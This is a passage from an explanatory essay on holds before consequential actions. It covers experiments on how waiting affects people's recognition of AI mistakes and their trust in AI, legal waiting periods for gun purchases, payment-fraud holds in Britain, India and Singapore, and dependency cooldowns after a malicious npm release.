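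Rule-makers expected gamblers to open fewer boxes when given more time. They predicted an average of 12.2 boxes if gamblers chose immediately, 11.1 after a delay and 10.9 with a chance to revise. Grossmann suggests that rule-makers may have intended the wait for people who take slightly too much risk and the cap for those who take far too much. This would explain the results, but rule-makers were not asked about their reasons.

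The experiment also can't show whether waiting improves decisions, because only four people played the gamble, one in each version. "Too much risk" meant more risk than the rule-maker thought wise. On average, rule-makers thought people should open 9.6 boxes, but expected winnings are highest at 12 or 13, so a gambler who opened 12 after a day's thought might not have made a mistake.

### From seconds to days

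The catch rate is the probability that someone looks at a mistaken action before the hold ends, multiplied by the probability that they then recognise the mistake and cancel it. These experiments mainly test whether people recognise mistakes, because the researchers paid participants to look at a screen and answer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's administrators open 60% of deletion warnings within a day and recognise half of the mistakes they look at. They then catch 30% of mistakes. If a two-day hold means they open 90% of warnings, they catch 45%. If better information in the warning instead raises recognition from 50% to 70%, they catch 42% within one day, with no added delay. A company should therefore find out whether its administrators are missing warnings or misreading them before it lengthens a hold.

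The experiments can't show how recognition improves over hours. In Rastogi's experiment, which stopped at 25 seconds, the share of reversed predictions that people rejected rose by about one percentage point per second. At that rate, people would reject all of them within about a minute. The trend must level off somewhere, but the experiment was too short to show where.

The AI made mistakes far more often in these experiments than it is likely to in a working system. It was wrong about a quarter of the meals in Buçinca's study and about 40% of the cases in Rastogi's. In Buçinca's study, forcing people to think raised correct answers by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered them by roughly five when it was right. If only 1% of actions were mistaken and these effects stayed the same, forcing people to think would reduce harm overall only if missing a mistake did more than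 about 26 times as much harm as rejecting a correct action. That may well be true of deleting a production database, but not of a routine payment. The effects might also change, since people who almost never see an error have less reason to look for one.

Higher stakes, however, could make people more careful, since *Is That Clear?* notes that people rely less on bad advice when checking is more worthwhile. Buçinca and colleagues paid each person $2.50, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch. An administrator who could lose a company's records has more reason to check than someone replacing the rice in a pictured meal. But experts can still accept bad advice, as the doctors who accepted wrong diagnoses did.

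The kind of question also matters, and *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) observes that earlier studies mostly used multiple-choice questions with right and wrong answers. Whether someone wanted a database deleted may depend on a conversation the reviewer never saw, which they can't discover by studying the warning for longer. Over a day, the reviewer could ask a colleague, new information could arrive, or a frightened customer could calm down. A 30-second wait leaves almost no time for any of this, so these experiments may underestimate how much a long hold can help when someone uses the time.

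A company could separately measure whether people look at a warning and whether they recognize a mistaken deletion. It would randomly assign holds of different lengths to pending deletions, record when someone opens each warning, and ask the owners of completed deletions whether they had wanted the deletion. None of these experiments used this design.

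## Experiments on how waiting affects trust

A hold that helps people catch mistakes can still fail if they dislike it enough to switch it off or stop using the system. Most experiments on this problem measure *trust*, which is an attitude towards a system. *Reliance* matters more for a hold, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes it as a choice about how to behave. Someone may use a system they distrust, or abandon a trusted one because it is slow.

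The experiments also varied response time rather than the length of a hold on a pending action. Participants either waited for an answer or read that one had taken a long time, and they had no action to cancel.

### Slow predictions

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants. In most of them, people imagined working for a university or a company and rated predictions from a colleague or from an algorithm called StatCast. They read that each prediction had come quickly (for example, "straight away") or slowly ("after a long pause"), but they didn't experience the wait themselves.

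People generally rated slow predictions from algorithms as less accurate than fast ones, and slow predictions from humans as more accurate. The table gives these differences as standardised effect sizes. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large, and a minus sign means people rated the slow predictions lower. The football ratings combine accuracy and persuasiveness.

| What the predictions were about | Participants | Slow algorithm | Slow human |
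|---|---|---|---|
| Students' success | 304 | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| Product sales | 302 | −0.14 | +0.15 |
| Product sales, with a question about effort | 486 | −0.14 | +0.85 |
| Students' success, easy and hard cases | 100 | Not significant | +0.67 |
| Staff absences, easy and hard cases | 100 | Not significant | +0.43 |
| Football results | 236 | −0.26 | Not tested |
| Football results, with a bonus | 200 | −0.39 | Not tested |

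Participants rated slow algorithms only slightly lower than fast ones in the studies that also had them rate humans. In the largest study, the fast algorithm averaged 4.91 on a seven-point scale and the slow one 4.69. The slow human averaged 4.85, but the fast human averaged only 3.34, well below even the slow algorithm.

Efendić and colleagues explain the contrast through effort and difficulty. About 81% of participants in that study said that predicting sales was difficult for a human, and 79% said it was easy for an algorithm. Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both humans and algorithms. They rated a human's prediction as more accurate when they thought the human had made more effort, but an algorithm's apparent effort did not affect how accurate they thought its prediction was.

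This explains why responding slowly did not increase trust in algorithms, but not why it reduced trust. The researchers suggest that people may take slowness as a sign of faulty software, but they did not test this.

Two studies tested the effect of difficulty by telling participants that a prediction was easy because nine or ten useful facts were available, or very difficult because there were only one or two. People rated slow predictions as more accurate when the task was difficult. When it was easy, they rated slow predictions as less accurate in one study and about the same in the other. The pattern was similar whether a human or an algorithm made the prediction, though only about 50 people in each study judged an algorithm. A slow response may therefore reduce trust less, or even increase it, when people think the system has a hard problem to solve.

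Two of the studies looked at what people would do with a slow prediction. In one, people were more inclined to ignore StatCast and ask a colleague when it was slow (3.90 out of 7) than when it was fast (3.48). A separate group of 50 people who knew nothing about its speed scored 3.54, so it seems that slowness lowered trust in the algorithm and speed raised it only slightly.

In the other experiment, participants saw 12 football predictions with response times of about 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. They chose three and received five pence for each one that came true. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of their choices, although the researchers had assigned the times at random, so speed was unrelated to accuracy. Americans, who knew less about English football, favoured the fast predictions more strongly than British participants did.

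The penalty also grew as people saw more predictions. In the football study without a bonus, each person saw only fast or only slow predictions. The gap between the two groups' ratings widened from 0.44 points on the first prediction to 0.78 on the twelfth, almost entirely because ratings of the slow algorithm fell. If people react to holds in the same way, a short trial would underestimate how much trust a company loses.

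### Slow answers from a chatbot

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 participants each complete three tasks with a chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Half had creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the others had advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who was thinking of changing careers. The chatbot took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to show its first word, depending on the participant's group, and then displayed the rest at a fixed speed.

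People rated the answers as less thoughtful when they waited 2 seconds (5.76 out of 7) than when they waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also found the answers less useful after 2 seconds (6.19) than after 9 (6.44), but usefulness at 20 seconds did not differ significantly from either. The evidence is stronger for thoughtfulness (p = 0.007) than for usefulness (p = 0.028), which could more easily be a chance result because the researchers compared seven ratings.

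The length of the wait did not significantly affect trust. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I trust the information provided by the AI assistant", and the group averages ranged from 5.80 to 6.19, even with waits of 20 seconds. Tan and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small loss of trust. The length of the wait also did not significantly affect how many requests people made, how often they copied answers or how frustrated they felt.

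Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay and described its influence in their comments, about 45% said it made little or no difference and 31% thought the AI was thinking or processing. The wait was acceptable to 14% if the answer was good, while 14% suspected a technical problem, such as a poor connection, and 7% found the wait unpleasant or disruptive. Worries about reliability were most common in the 20-second group, although its trust ratings were not significantly lower.

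These percentages can't show how a longer wait changes opinions, because only people who noticed a delay commented. About 27% noticed one at 2 seconds and 82% at 20 seconds.

A third experiment favours slow systems more clearly. In *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion*, Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues (2023) gave 116 students advice from an AI after a short or long response time and paid them according to their results. Students who waited longer showed less *algorithm aversion*, or reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, both on tasks that called for quick intuition and on tasks that called for careful thought. This is closer to Park's results than to those of Efendić and colleagues. Park found that people followed good algorithms more when the algorithms were slow.

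### Why the results differ

The length of the wait probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement. The slow football predictions took 11 to 13 seconds, not much longer than the 9-second wait that improved ratings of the chatbot.

People may have expected different things from the two systems. StatCast was a statistical algorithm, and most people thought its work was easy, so a delay had no obvious purpose. Tan's participants all used AI assistants at least once a month, and some chatbots now offer a slower mode that reasons for longer, so these participants may have learned that a better answer can take more time. If so, the 2020 result may not apply to current AI systems, and the 2026 result may change as people's expectations do.

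The participants also judged different qualities, because a slogan, unlike a football prediction, can be thoughtful or useful without being right or wrong. But the kind of task can't be the full explanation, because Tan and colleagues found no sign that waiting affected ratings of creative and advice tasks differently.

A slow response may also look worse when people can compare it with a fast one. Most of Efendić's participants saw the same algorithm respond at both speeds, whereas Tan's each experienced only one. When Efendić and colleagues reanalysed the studies that mixed speeds, using only the first prediction each person saw, speed made no difference to ratings of the algorithm. However, the football study without a bonus found a difference on the first prediction even though nobody in it saw both speeds.

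Neither team gave participants a reason for the delay. Tan and colleagues deliberately left out messages such as "thinking", but they cite research in which a message like "Analyzing your request..." increased trust. They also cite evidence that people lose confidence when a system is unexpectedly fast or slow. A predictable wait with a clear reason may therefore reduce trust less than the same wait without a reason, though these experiments didn't test this.

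In a supplementary study by Efendić, the effect of speed also depended on expertise. Participants learned how expert the human or algorithm was. They rated slow predictions as more accurate, even from an algorithm, when the source had average expertise, but speed had no effect when the source was an expert.

### Trust that a slow system hasn't earned

In Tan's experiment, the software requested an answer immediately and then held it back until the assigned time had passed. The delay therefore did not improve the answer, yet people judged it more thoughtful. Tan and colleagues warn that novices may be especially likely to trust slow answers too much, and that a delay meant to imitate deliberation can be deceptive. They still suggest that developers of writing and research tools might delay answers on purpose.

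*Worth the Wait?* argues against this, using data from compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models. To save money, the site sometimes reused an old answer and displayed it in a fraction of a second. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually but 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were also about 7 percentage points more likely to call the text incorrect when it appeared at once.

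When answers appeared gradually, however, those that took longer did not win significantly more votes. People seem to have responded to how the answer appeared rather than how long it took. This analysis covers the total time to complete an answer, while Tan and colleagues varied only the wait for the first word, so both results can be right.

A hold is dangerous if it reassures people but replaces actual checking. Suppose a company advertises a 48-hour "safety review" during which nobody reviews anything. Its customers may trust the system more and check its warnings less. In the earlier example, administrators opened 60% of warnings within a day and recognised half of the mistakes they saw, so they caught 30% of the mistakes. If the advertisement persuades them to open only 40% of warnings, they catch 20%.

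### When the wait is a hold

None of these experiments measured how a hold affects trust. Tan and colleagues leave AI tasks that take minutes or hours to future research, and Efendić and colleagues do the same for high-stakes decisions. Buçinca's 30-second wait came before advice rather than an action.

People may judge a hold differently from a slow answer. When an answer is late, they have to guess whether the system is still working on a hard problem or has broken down. In a well-designed hold, they already know what the system has decided, how long it will wait and how to cancel. A customer who has to wait 48 hours for a deletion is therefore more likely to ask whether the protection is worth the inconvenience than whether the deletion is difficult for the software.

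This could make people more patient with a hold, especially if they have lost data before. It could also make them less patient, because they know the action is ready and the owner has chosen to make them wait. Some might take the hold as an admission that the system often makes mistakes. The experiments on response time can't show which reaction is more common.

### A limit on lost trust

One way to account for trust is to require that a delay lowers expected harm without reducing trust too quickly. *Log 012* (2026), an informal draft published online, writes this as two conditions:

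E[H_τ] < E[H₀] and d(trust)/dτ > −ε

Here τ is the length of the delay, E[H₀] is the expected harm from acting immediately and E[H_τ] is the expected harm after waiting. The second condition means that each additional moment of delay must reduce trust by less than a tolerated amount, ε, which depends on the setting. The draft states the idea clearly but offers no evidence for it, and it doesn't specify how to measure trust or choose ε.

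The formula also limits the rate at which trust falls but not the total loss, so a company would need a second limit on the total. Suppose a company measures trust on a 100-point scale and tolerates a loss of one point per hour. A hold that lowers trust by 0.9 points per hour would pass however long it lasted, but after 48 hours trust would have fallen by about 43 points.

A more basic problem is that losing trust isn't always harmful. If people trust a system too much, a delay that makes them more sceptical may help them catch mistakes. It is therefore better to estimate how the delay will change people's behaviour and include the resulting harm in E[H_τ]. The second condition is then unnecessary, except as a warning sign when nobody can estimate that harm.

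*Log 012* also warns that attackers could use delays to wear down people's trust. For example, an attacker could keep triggering a bank's fraud checks with harmless payments until customers complain and the bank relaxes its rules.

### From lost trust to harm

Some evidence suggests that people act on their trust. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants had a conversation with an AI that could change their decision about whether to approve something. Those who trusted the AI's competence more relied on it somewhat more, but other kinds of trust did not significantly predict reliance. The researchers did not assign levels of trust at random, so something else may explain the link.

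Lost trust can lead people to bypass a hold. The harm depends on which actions are no longer held, as in the bypass calculation. People who find a hold pointless are probably most likely to override it when they feel sure of themselves. This does little harm if they are right, but someone who is confidently deleting the wrong database will also override the hold that was meant to catch the mistake.

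Some people may abandon a slow system even if their opinion of it hasn't changed. *Worth the Wait?* examined 324,029 conversations on compar:IA and used days when AI providers were congested to estimate the effect of slower answers. Doubling the wait lowered the chance that someone asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23%. Most of the drop came from the longest waits. In the slowest tenth of conversations, where the median wait was 111 seconds, people were 3.6 percentage points less likely to continue than in the fastest tenth.

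In data from 4.4 million ChatGPT replies on another site, WildChat, people were also less likely to continue after a slow reply. This may be a better guide to abandonment than Tan's experiment, in which people had to finish their tasks to be paid. But some people stop because they already have what they need, and leaving a conversation is much easier than replacing a bank or a hosting company.

Slower answers on compar:IA did not lose significantly more votes, so a survey of trust or quality could miss people who leave because of a delay. A company testing a hold should also count the customers who override it, use the service less or leave.

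The harm from abandonment depends on what people do instead. In the earlier example, acting immediately caused $10,000 of expected harm per action, and a 4.2-hour hold reduced this by $4,940. If a fifth of users move to a similar system without a hold, the average reduction falls to about $3,950, which still makes the hold worthwhile.

Suppose that those who leave do the work by hand and make three mistakes in every hundred actions, and nobody catches the mistakes. Their expected harm is $30,000 per action, $20,000 more than if the system had acted immediately. Once about 20% of users leave, this extra harm cancels the hold's benefit to those who stay. If people working by hand make only one mistake in 200 actions, their expected harm is $5,000, slightly less than with the hold, so their loss of trust in the automated system does no harm.

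## Waiting periods set by law for gun purchases and bank transfers

A wait that the law imposes on every shop or bank is harder to avoid than a slow chatbot, which people can leave for a faster one. Legal waiting periods also last hours or days and involve real losses, so they are closer to a hold than the experiments were. The best-studied case involves no automation. Many US states have at some time made people wait between buying a handgun and collecting it. Because states introduced and repealed these laws at different times, researchers can estimate how the laws affected deaths.

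### Handgun waiting periods

The waiting period for a gun purchase is typically two to seven days. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) suggests that this delay might save lives because rage and suicidal impulses tend to pass, and the opportunity to use the gun may pass too. Some people with a temporary reason for wanting to hurt someone may not buy a gun at all.

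To test this, they compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change elsewhere over the same years. If deaths fell by 20% in the first group and 5% in the second, for example, the method would credit the law with roughly the difference. This removes the influence of anything that stays constant within a state or affects every state equally. Their equation is:

ln(death rate) = state effect + year effect + βW + γB + controls

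Luca and colleagues studied every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014, accounting for whether states required background checks on sales by gun dealers. They found that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%, or 36 deaths a year in an average state, though the margin of error is wide, from roughly 5% to 28%. Gun suicides fell by 7% to 11%, depending on the controls, which included income, poverty, alcohol consumption and age.

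States choose when to pass gun laws, however, and policing or drug use may change at the same time. The Brady Act, a federal law, provided a second test. From February 1994, it required background checks on handgun sales by dealers and a five-day wait to allow time for the checks. An instant check replaced the wait in November 1998. Between those dates, 19 states had a waiting period only because of the federal law, and their gun homicides fell by 17% and gun suicides by 6% relative to the other states.

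This second test has a weakness too, because the Brady Act introduced background checks along with the wait. Luca and colleagues can separate the two effects only because some states had one without the other. When they left out background checks and the other controls, the estimated fall in gun homicides was about 10% and not statistically significant. The classification of states also matters, and Luca and colleagues classified 16 states differently from an earlier study of the Brady Act, including Tennessee, which already had a 15-day wait.

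The result for suicides is less certain. When Luca and colleagues added a separate long-term trend for each state to the controls, the fall in gun suicides shrank to about 1%, which could easily be due to chance, and suicides by other methods appeared to rise. The fall in gun homicides shrank too, but only to about 12%. Homicides by other means didn't change significantly in any of these comparisons, so people who had to wait for a gun don't seem to have killed with something else.

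### Later estimates

Later studies tend to support the effect on suicides and cast doubt on the effect on homicides. *Study shows that gun purchase delays can reduce suicide rates*, a news item from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes an analysis of the years 1990 to 2013. The analysis found fewer gun suicides, no matching rise in other suicides and no effect on homicides.

*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimated the effects of six kinds of gun law together, from the fifth year after each law began. Its estimates for waiting periods are much smaller than those of Luca and colleagues, and every 95% interval includes zero. The interval for gun homicides runs from a 13% fall to a 14% rise, which excludes the 17% fall that Luca and colleagues estimated.

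*The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) used county records from 1959 to 2019 and found a larger effect on suicides. Each additional day of waiting was also associated with fewer gun suicides, as expected if suicidal crises take time to pass.

ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarises a 2025 paper by Arnold and Priestley, who looked at how far people lived from a state without a waiting period. The laws lowered suicide rates most in counties at least 50 miles from such a state. Closer to the border, people could more easily drive across and buy a gun there. This bypass weakened the waiting period even though the law allowed no exception.

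| Study | Change in gun homicides | Change in gun suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues, all changes in the law | −17% | −7% to −11% |
| Luca and colleagues, Brady Act | −17% | −6% |
| Study described by UAB | No effect on homicides | Substantial fall |
| *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* | −1% | −2% |
| Arnold and Priestley, summarised by ICPSR | Not reported | −5% |
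| Hadah and colleagues | Not studied | −12% |

The largest estimate for suicides warrants some caution. Hadah and colleagues also studied states that repealed their waiting periods, where gun suicides rose by 4.5% but suicides by other means rose by 12.6%. There is no obvious reason why ending a waiting period for guns would increase suicides by other means, so something else was probably changing in those states.

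Their figures for separate groups are also hard to reconcile with the overall figure. They report that gun suicides fell by 14.4 per 100,000 among white people, who are most of the population, but by only 0.92 per 100,000 overall. Their percentages imply starting rates of about 39 per 100,000 for white people and about 8 per 100,000 for everyone.

The research organisation RAND published the fifth edition of its review of gun policy research in January 2026, drawing on 207 studies (RAND, 2026). *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that RAND found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, and limited evidence that they reduce total suicides and gun homicides. These ratings describe how sure RAND is that an effect exists, not how large it is. The review covers studies published through 2024, so it leaves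 out the two most recent studies in the table.

Napoletano also reports major gaps in research on defensive gun use. Someone who buys a gun because a former partner is threatening them may be in danger during the wait. That danger should count as a harm of delay, but these estimates of lives saved would include it only if it led to a death.

### What carries over to automated decisions

If waiting periods for gun purchases work, it is because the buyer's state of mind changes during the wait, even if nobody finds an error in the order. A program doesn't calm down, so the gun studies support delaying only orders that come from a person in a temporary state, such as an angry employee who tells an AI agent to delete a shared folder.

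Even then, the comparison makes a hold look more effective than it is. A gun buyer who has second thoughts can just not go back to the shop, whereas an employee under a hold must remember to cancel, because the deletion goes ahead if nobody responds. A more equivalent system would ask the employee to confirm the deletion the next day and cancel it if they didn't answer.

The 17% is a share of all gun homicides, not just those by recent buyers. It includes homicides by people who had owned their guns for years, which a waiting period can't prevent. For the estimate to be right, at least a sixth of gun homicides must depend on someone getting a gun without a few days' delay. Luca and colleagues used death records rather than purchase records, so they couldn't check whether this is plausible.

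The border effect applies more directly to automated decisions. Railway's dashboard made customers wait but its API didn't. If an organisation puts a hold on one system, staff or their agents may use another instead.

Bank transfers are a better match for automated decisions. A frightened or deceived person gives the order, and software carries it out within seconds.

### Britain's hold on suspicious payments

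In *authorised push payment* fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending the money themselves. The bank's security checks don't help much, because the real customer passes them. Since 30 October 2024, UK law has allowed banks and other payment firms to delay such a payment while they investigate.

*Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of India, gives the limit as 72 hours, or roughly three business days. *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, gives the exact rule, which lets a bank hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. The 72 hours probably count only the time that the new law added. A bank that receives an order on a Thursday has until the end of Friday to find grounds for suspicion, and can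 then hold the money until the end of the following Wednesday.

The bank needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The FCA says this means more than speculation but less than knowledge, and that the suspicion needs an objective basis in fact. An unusual payment is a reason to look further, but it isn't enough on its own, because even people with regular habits sometimes make one.

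Under the guidance, the bank may delay a payment only to contact the customer, the police or another firm involved, and must release the money as soon as it has established that it should. Always waiting until the fourth day would break this rule. By the end of the next business day, the bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and anything it needs from them, unless telling them would be unlawful. The FCA adds that customers will probably need to reach a human being.

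This hold is much more active than Railway's timer. A bank employee has a reason to suspect this particular payment, a duty to use the time and someone to call. But the customer may trust the fraudster more than the bank, and some firms told the FCA that if they refused a payment, the customer might send the money through another bank. The final guidance confirms that a bank may try to talk the customer out of the payment, but the hold gives it no new power to refuse. If the bank is still suspicious on the fourth day but has learned nothing more, it has to decide under the old rules.

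Respondents to the FCA's draft disagreed about how much discretion to give banks. The draft included a list of warning signs. Most of the firms that commented on the list wanted to change or remove it, partly because fraudsters change their methods and partly because banks might delay every payment that showed one of the signs. Others supported the list as a protection for legitimate payments, but the FCA removed it.

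When a bank wrongly delays a payment, it bears only part of the cost. It must cover the charges and interest if the delay makes a customer late with a credit card payment, but it owes nothing if the customer misses an investment opportunity. Merchants can also lose out. Some firms warned that a merchant might think a customer had cancelled, keep the goods, and then receive the money days later.

A separate UK requirement to reimburse victims of this kind of fraud began on 7 October 2024. A bank that may have to reimburse victims of fraud it misses, but bears only part of the harm from a needless delay, has an incentive to hold too many payments, though the FCA's conditions discourage this.

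### India's proposed one-hour hold

In April 2026, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) proposed a fixed hold. Reports of digital payment fraud in India had risen from 260,000 in 2021 to 2.8 million in 2025, and the sums involved had grown from ₹5.5 billion to ₹229 billion. According to the RBI, criminals now rarely take over accounts, and most of the fraud consists of payments victims make themselves.

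Under the proposal, a transfer of ₹10,000 or more (a little over $100) from an individual or small business would wait an hour at the payer's bank. The bank would provisionally take the money from the account, and the payer could cancel for any reason. If the transfer looked unusual, the bank could explain its suspicion and ask the payer to confirm, and it would send the money if they did.

The RBI's main argument is that fraudsters use urgency and constant pressure to keep victims from thinking, and an hour's wait could break that psychological hold. The wait could also give the bank time to notice the fraud. But a fraudster can stay on the phone for an hour, and the paper includes no evidence about how many victims would cancel within that time.

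Payments to merchants, recurring payments and cheques would be exempt. Merchants are already vetted before they can accept payments, and their customers can usually dispute a charge, whereas a transfer between accounts has no comparable protection. Payers could approve a recipient in advance or override the hold for an urgent transfer.

The ₹10,000 threshold targets the harm well, because transfers above it account for about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money. If those shares held in 2025, the average case involved about ₹179,000 above the threshold and about ₹2,200 below it. A fraudster could keep each request below the threshold, but would then need about 18 transfers to collect ₹179,000, and each one gives the victim another chance to become suspicious.

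These figures cover only fraud, but whether a hold breaks even also depends on how many honest transfers it delays. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 10,000 transfers above the threshold is fraudulent and a fifth of victims cancel within the hour. The hold then saves about ₹3.60 per transfer, so it is worthwhile only if an hour's delay costs the average honest payer less than that. If a bank held only suspicious transfers, one in ten of which was fraudulent, and a fifth of victims still cancelled, the hold would be worthwhile at a cost of up to nearly ₹4,000 per honest transfer. A hold of several days can therefore make sense for payments a British bank suspects, but a hold on every large transfer has to be short.

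The RBI lists several objections to its own idea:

- Banks and payment systems would have to pay for new ways to queue and cancel transfers.
- A delay conflicts with the purpose of instant payments.
- Customers may not understand why some payments wait and others don't.
- Fraudsters may persuade victims to use the override.

The last is the most serious because the bypass formula showed that a hold can do more harm than having no hold when mainly victims use the override.

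In the same paper, the RBI proposed that people aged 70 or over, and people with disabilities, should name a trusted person to authenticate transfers above ₹50,000. Leaving the scheme or changing the trusted person would take 24 hours, so a fraudster couldn't talk them out of the protection during a single call. A similar wait before a newly approved recipient becomes exempt would close part of the gap in the one-hour hold. It wouldn't help with the override for urgent transfers, which has to work immediately to be useful.

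Unlike a timer, the trusted person can also judge the payment, and because they aren't on the phone with the fraudster, they can do so calmly even if the payer can't. However, the payer gives someone with no legal interest in the account the power to block a transfer, and may have to wait if that person is busy.

### What India decided after May 2026

Kawale reported in *RBI proposes 1-hour delay for digital payments above ₹10,000 to curb fraud* that the public could comment on the RBI's paper until 8 May. The RBI would then consider draft rules.

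The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) first adopted a different delay. NDTV Profit's *RBI Consolidates Cybersecurity Rules, Prescribes New Safeguards For Non-Bank Payment Firms* (2026) describes directions of 5 November for payment companies that aren't banks. These companies must block online transactions for at least 12 hours after a customer changes the phone number or email address linked to a payment account. Large and medium-sized companies had to comply immediately, and small ones have until April 2028.

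Later that month, the RBI proposed rules for bank transfers. According to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026), account holders could choose a trusted person who authenticates transfers within one hour. Banks would have to offer an emergency stop switch and take responsibility for losses caused by their negligence. The rules would apply from 2027. Amar Ujala's *स्टॉप स्विच सुविधा* (2026) describes the switch as a way for customers to stop online payments with one click.

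It is unclear from the newspapers' summaries whether the RBI has kept the one-hour hold on all transfers above ₹10,000. They do describe a stop switch, which helps people who have already realised that something is wrong, whereas a hold is meant to give them time to realise it. If a transfer fails when the trusted person doesn't answer within the hour, the rule requires that person's approval, but if the transfer goes ahead, the rule only delays it while a second person can check it.

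### Singapore's cooling-off periods

According to the RBI, Singapore requires banks to impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours when a customer activates digital banking on a new device, resets important login details or makes a first transfer to a new recipient. During that time, the bank may suspend or limit outgoing payments.

| | Britain | India, April 2026 proposal | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
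| What starts the delay | Reasonable suspicion of fraud | A transfer of ₹10,000 or more | A new device, reset login details or a new recipient |
| How long it lasts | Until the end of the fourth business day at most | One hour | At least 12 hours |
| What happens meanwhile | The bank investigates and contacts the payer | The payer can cancel, and the bank may ask for confirmation | The bank may suspend or limit payments |

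The first two triggers in Singapore mainly protect against a thief who has stolen someone's login details. The thief has to wait half a day, which gives the real customer time to notice and call the bank. India's new 12-hour rule for changes of phone number or email works the same way. The RBI considers account takeovers negligible, but they may stay rare only while such protections exist.

Delaying the first transfer to a new recipient also helps people who have been deceived, since they have usually never paid the fraudster before. It doesn't delay regular payments, so it probably holds up fewer honest transfers than India's threshold would. But a fraudster could get around the delay by asking for a small first payment and waiting 12 hours before asking for the rest.

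### Measuring losses and delays to honest payments

There is much less evidence about the effects of these payment holds than about the effects of gun laws. The RBI describes the British and Singaporean rules but gives no figures for how they changed losses. The FCA published its guidance less than a month after the UK rule took effect, too early to report results.

Under the guidance, banks should record the number and value of delayed payments, the reasons for suspicion, the length of each delay and whether they completed or refused the payment. The FCA planned to collect this information through its ordinary supervision at first and later consult on a permanent system.

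These records would show how many payments were delayed and for how long, but not directly how many of the delays were justified. A completed payment may be legitimate or a fraud that the victim insisted on going ahead with, and a refused payment may have been legitimate too. To tell these cases apart, a bank would have to follow up with customers some weeks later.

Comparing losses before and after a new rule is also a poor way to judge its effect. In India, the value of reported fraud tripled in 2024 and then rose by only 0.4% in 2025, without the one-hour hold. If the RBI had introduced the hold at the start of 2025, people might well have credited the hold with the slowdown. In Britain, the hold and the reimbursement requirement began within about three weeks of each other, so a fall in losses since then wouldn't show which one caused it.

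The gun studies could compare states that changed their laws at different times. A central bank could make a similar comparison possible by introducing a hold on transfers at some banks several months before others. It would need to count losses across all the banks, because a victim whose transfer is on hold at one bank may send the money from another, just as gun buyers near a state border can shop in the next state. To estimate the harm done by the delay, it could ask a random sample of honest payers what the hold had prevented them from doing.

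## Records from software updates and trading halts

Central banks have published little about what their payment holds achieve. Software registries and financial exchanges have better records, because they log the time of every release or trade. These logs show how quickly people find a malicious release and what buyers and sellers do after a halt, but not what would have happened without the wait.

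### How a bad release spreads

A registry is a public store from which developers download packages. Nesbitt notes that on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, anyone can install a new release within seconds of its publication. Few developers have time to follow every package they use, so many rely on Dependabot or a similar tool called Renovate. These tools check the registry on a schedule. When they find a newer version, they edit the project's list of packages and open a *pull request*, a proposed change that maintainers can accept or reject. Some projects accept these proposals automatically.

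On 31 March 2026, an attacker used a stolen access token to publish two malicious versions of axios, a package that JavaScript programs use to send web requests. According to GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning*, the attacker uploaded the first malicious version at 00:20, and Dependabot added it to a public project within five minutes.

GitGuardian, a security company, found at least 895 public projects that switched to a malicious version, and could still examine 527 of them. In 313, the change was made directly to the code, and in 214 it came through a pull request. Bots opened 154 of those pull requests. Projects merged 95 of them, including 50 that a bot merged without a person's approval. The JHipster project received its pull request 40 minutes after the attack began and merged it automatically 16 minutes later.

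According to Heffner, the security company Socket flagged the release within about six minutes of publication, but npm took about three more hours to remove it. Even a scanner that fast was a minute too late for the first project, and a warning does little good if update tools keep installing the package until the registry removes it.

A cooldown interrupts this process before the pull request. The tool checks how long ago a release was published and ignores it if it is too new. If the registry removes the release in the meantime, the tool never proposes it. Unlike Railway's customers, the project's owner doesn't have to notice or cancel anything. Researchers, scanning companies and the registry find and remove bad releases, so the catch rate depends almost entirely on them.

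Delaying the proposal of an update is safer than delaying only its acceptance, because many projects test proposed changes automatically, and the test may install and run the new code before anyone has looked at it. GitGuardian saw this in another attack that month, when projects ran a malicious version of a tool called trivy-action as part of their own tests.

The tool also has to count the delay from the date a release was published. Nesbitt describes how Dependabot's cooldown for GitHub Actions, the scripts that build and test projects on GitHub, counts from the date of the underlying code instead, so code written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day cooldown.

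### How many attacks a wait would have stopped

In November 2025, Woodruff argued for cooldowns based on the count mentioned earlier, in which eight of ten attacks had a window of less than a week. In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, Willison (2025) quotes Woodruff's conclusion that cooldowns are "empirically effective" and usually free to set up.

insanitybit (2025), a critic who replied the next day, accepted only that they are easy. Users have to wait longer for bug fixes and security patches, so a cooldown has a cost even if installing one doesn't. insanitybit also doubted that cooldowns work.

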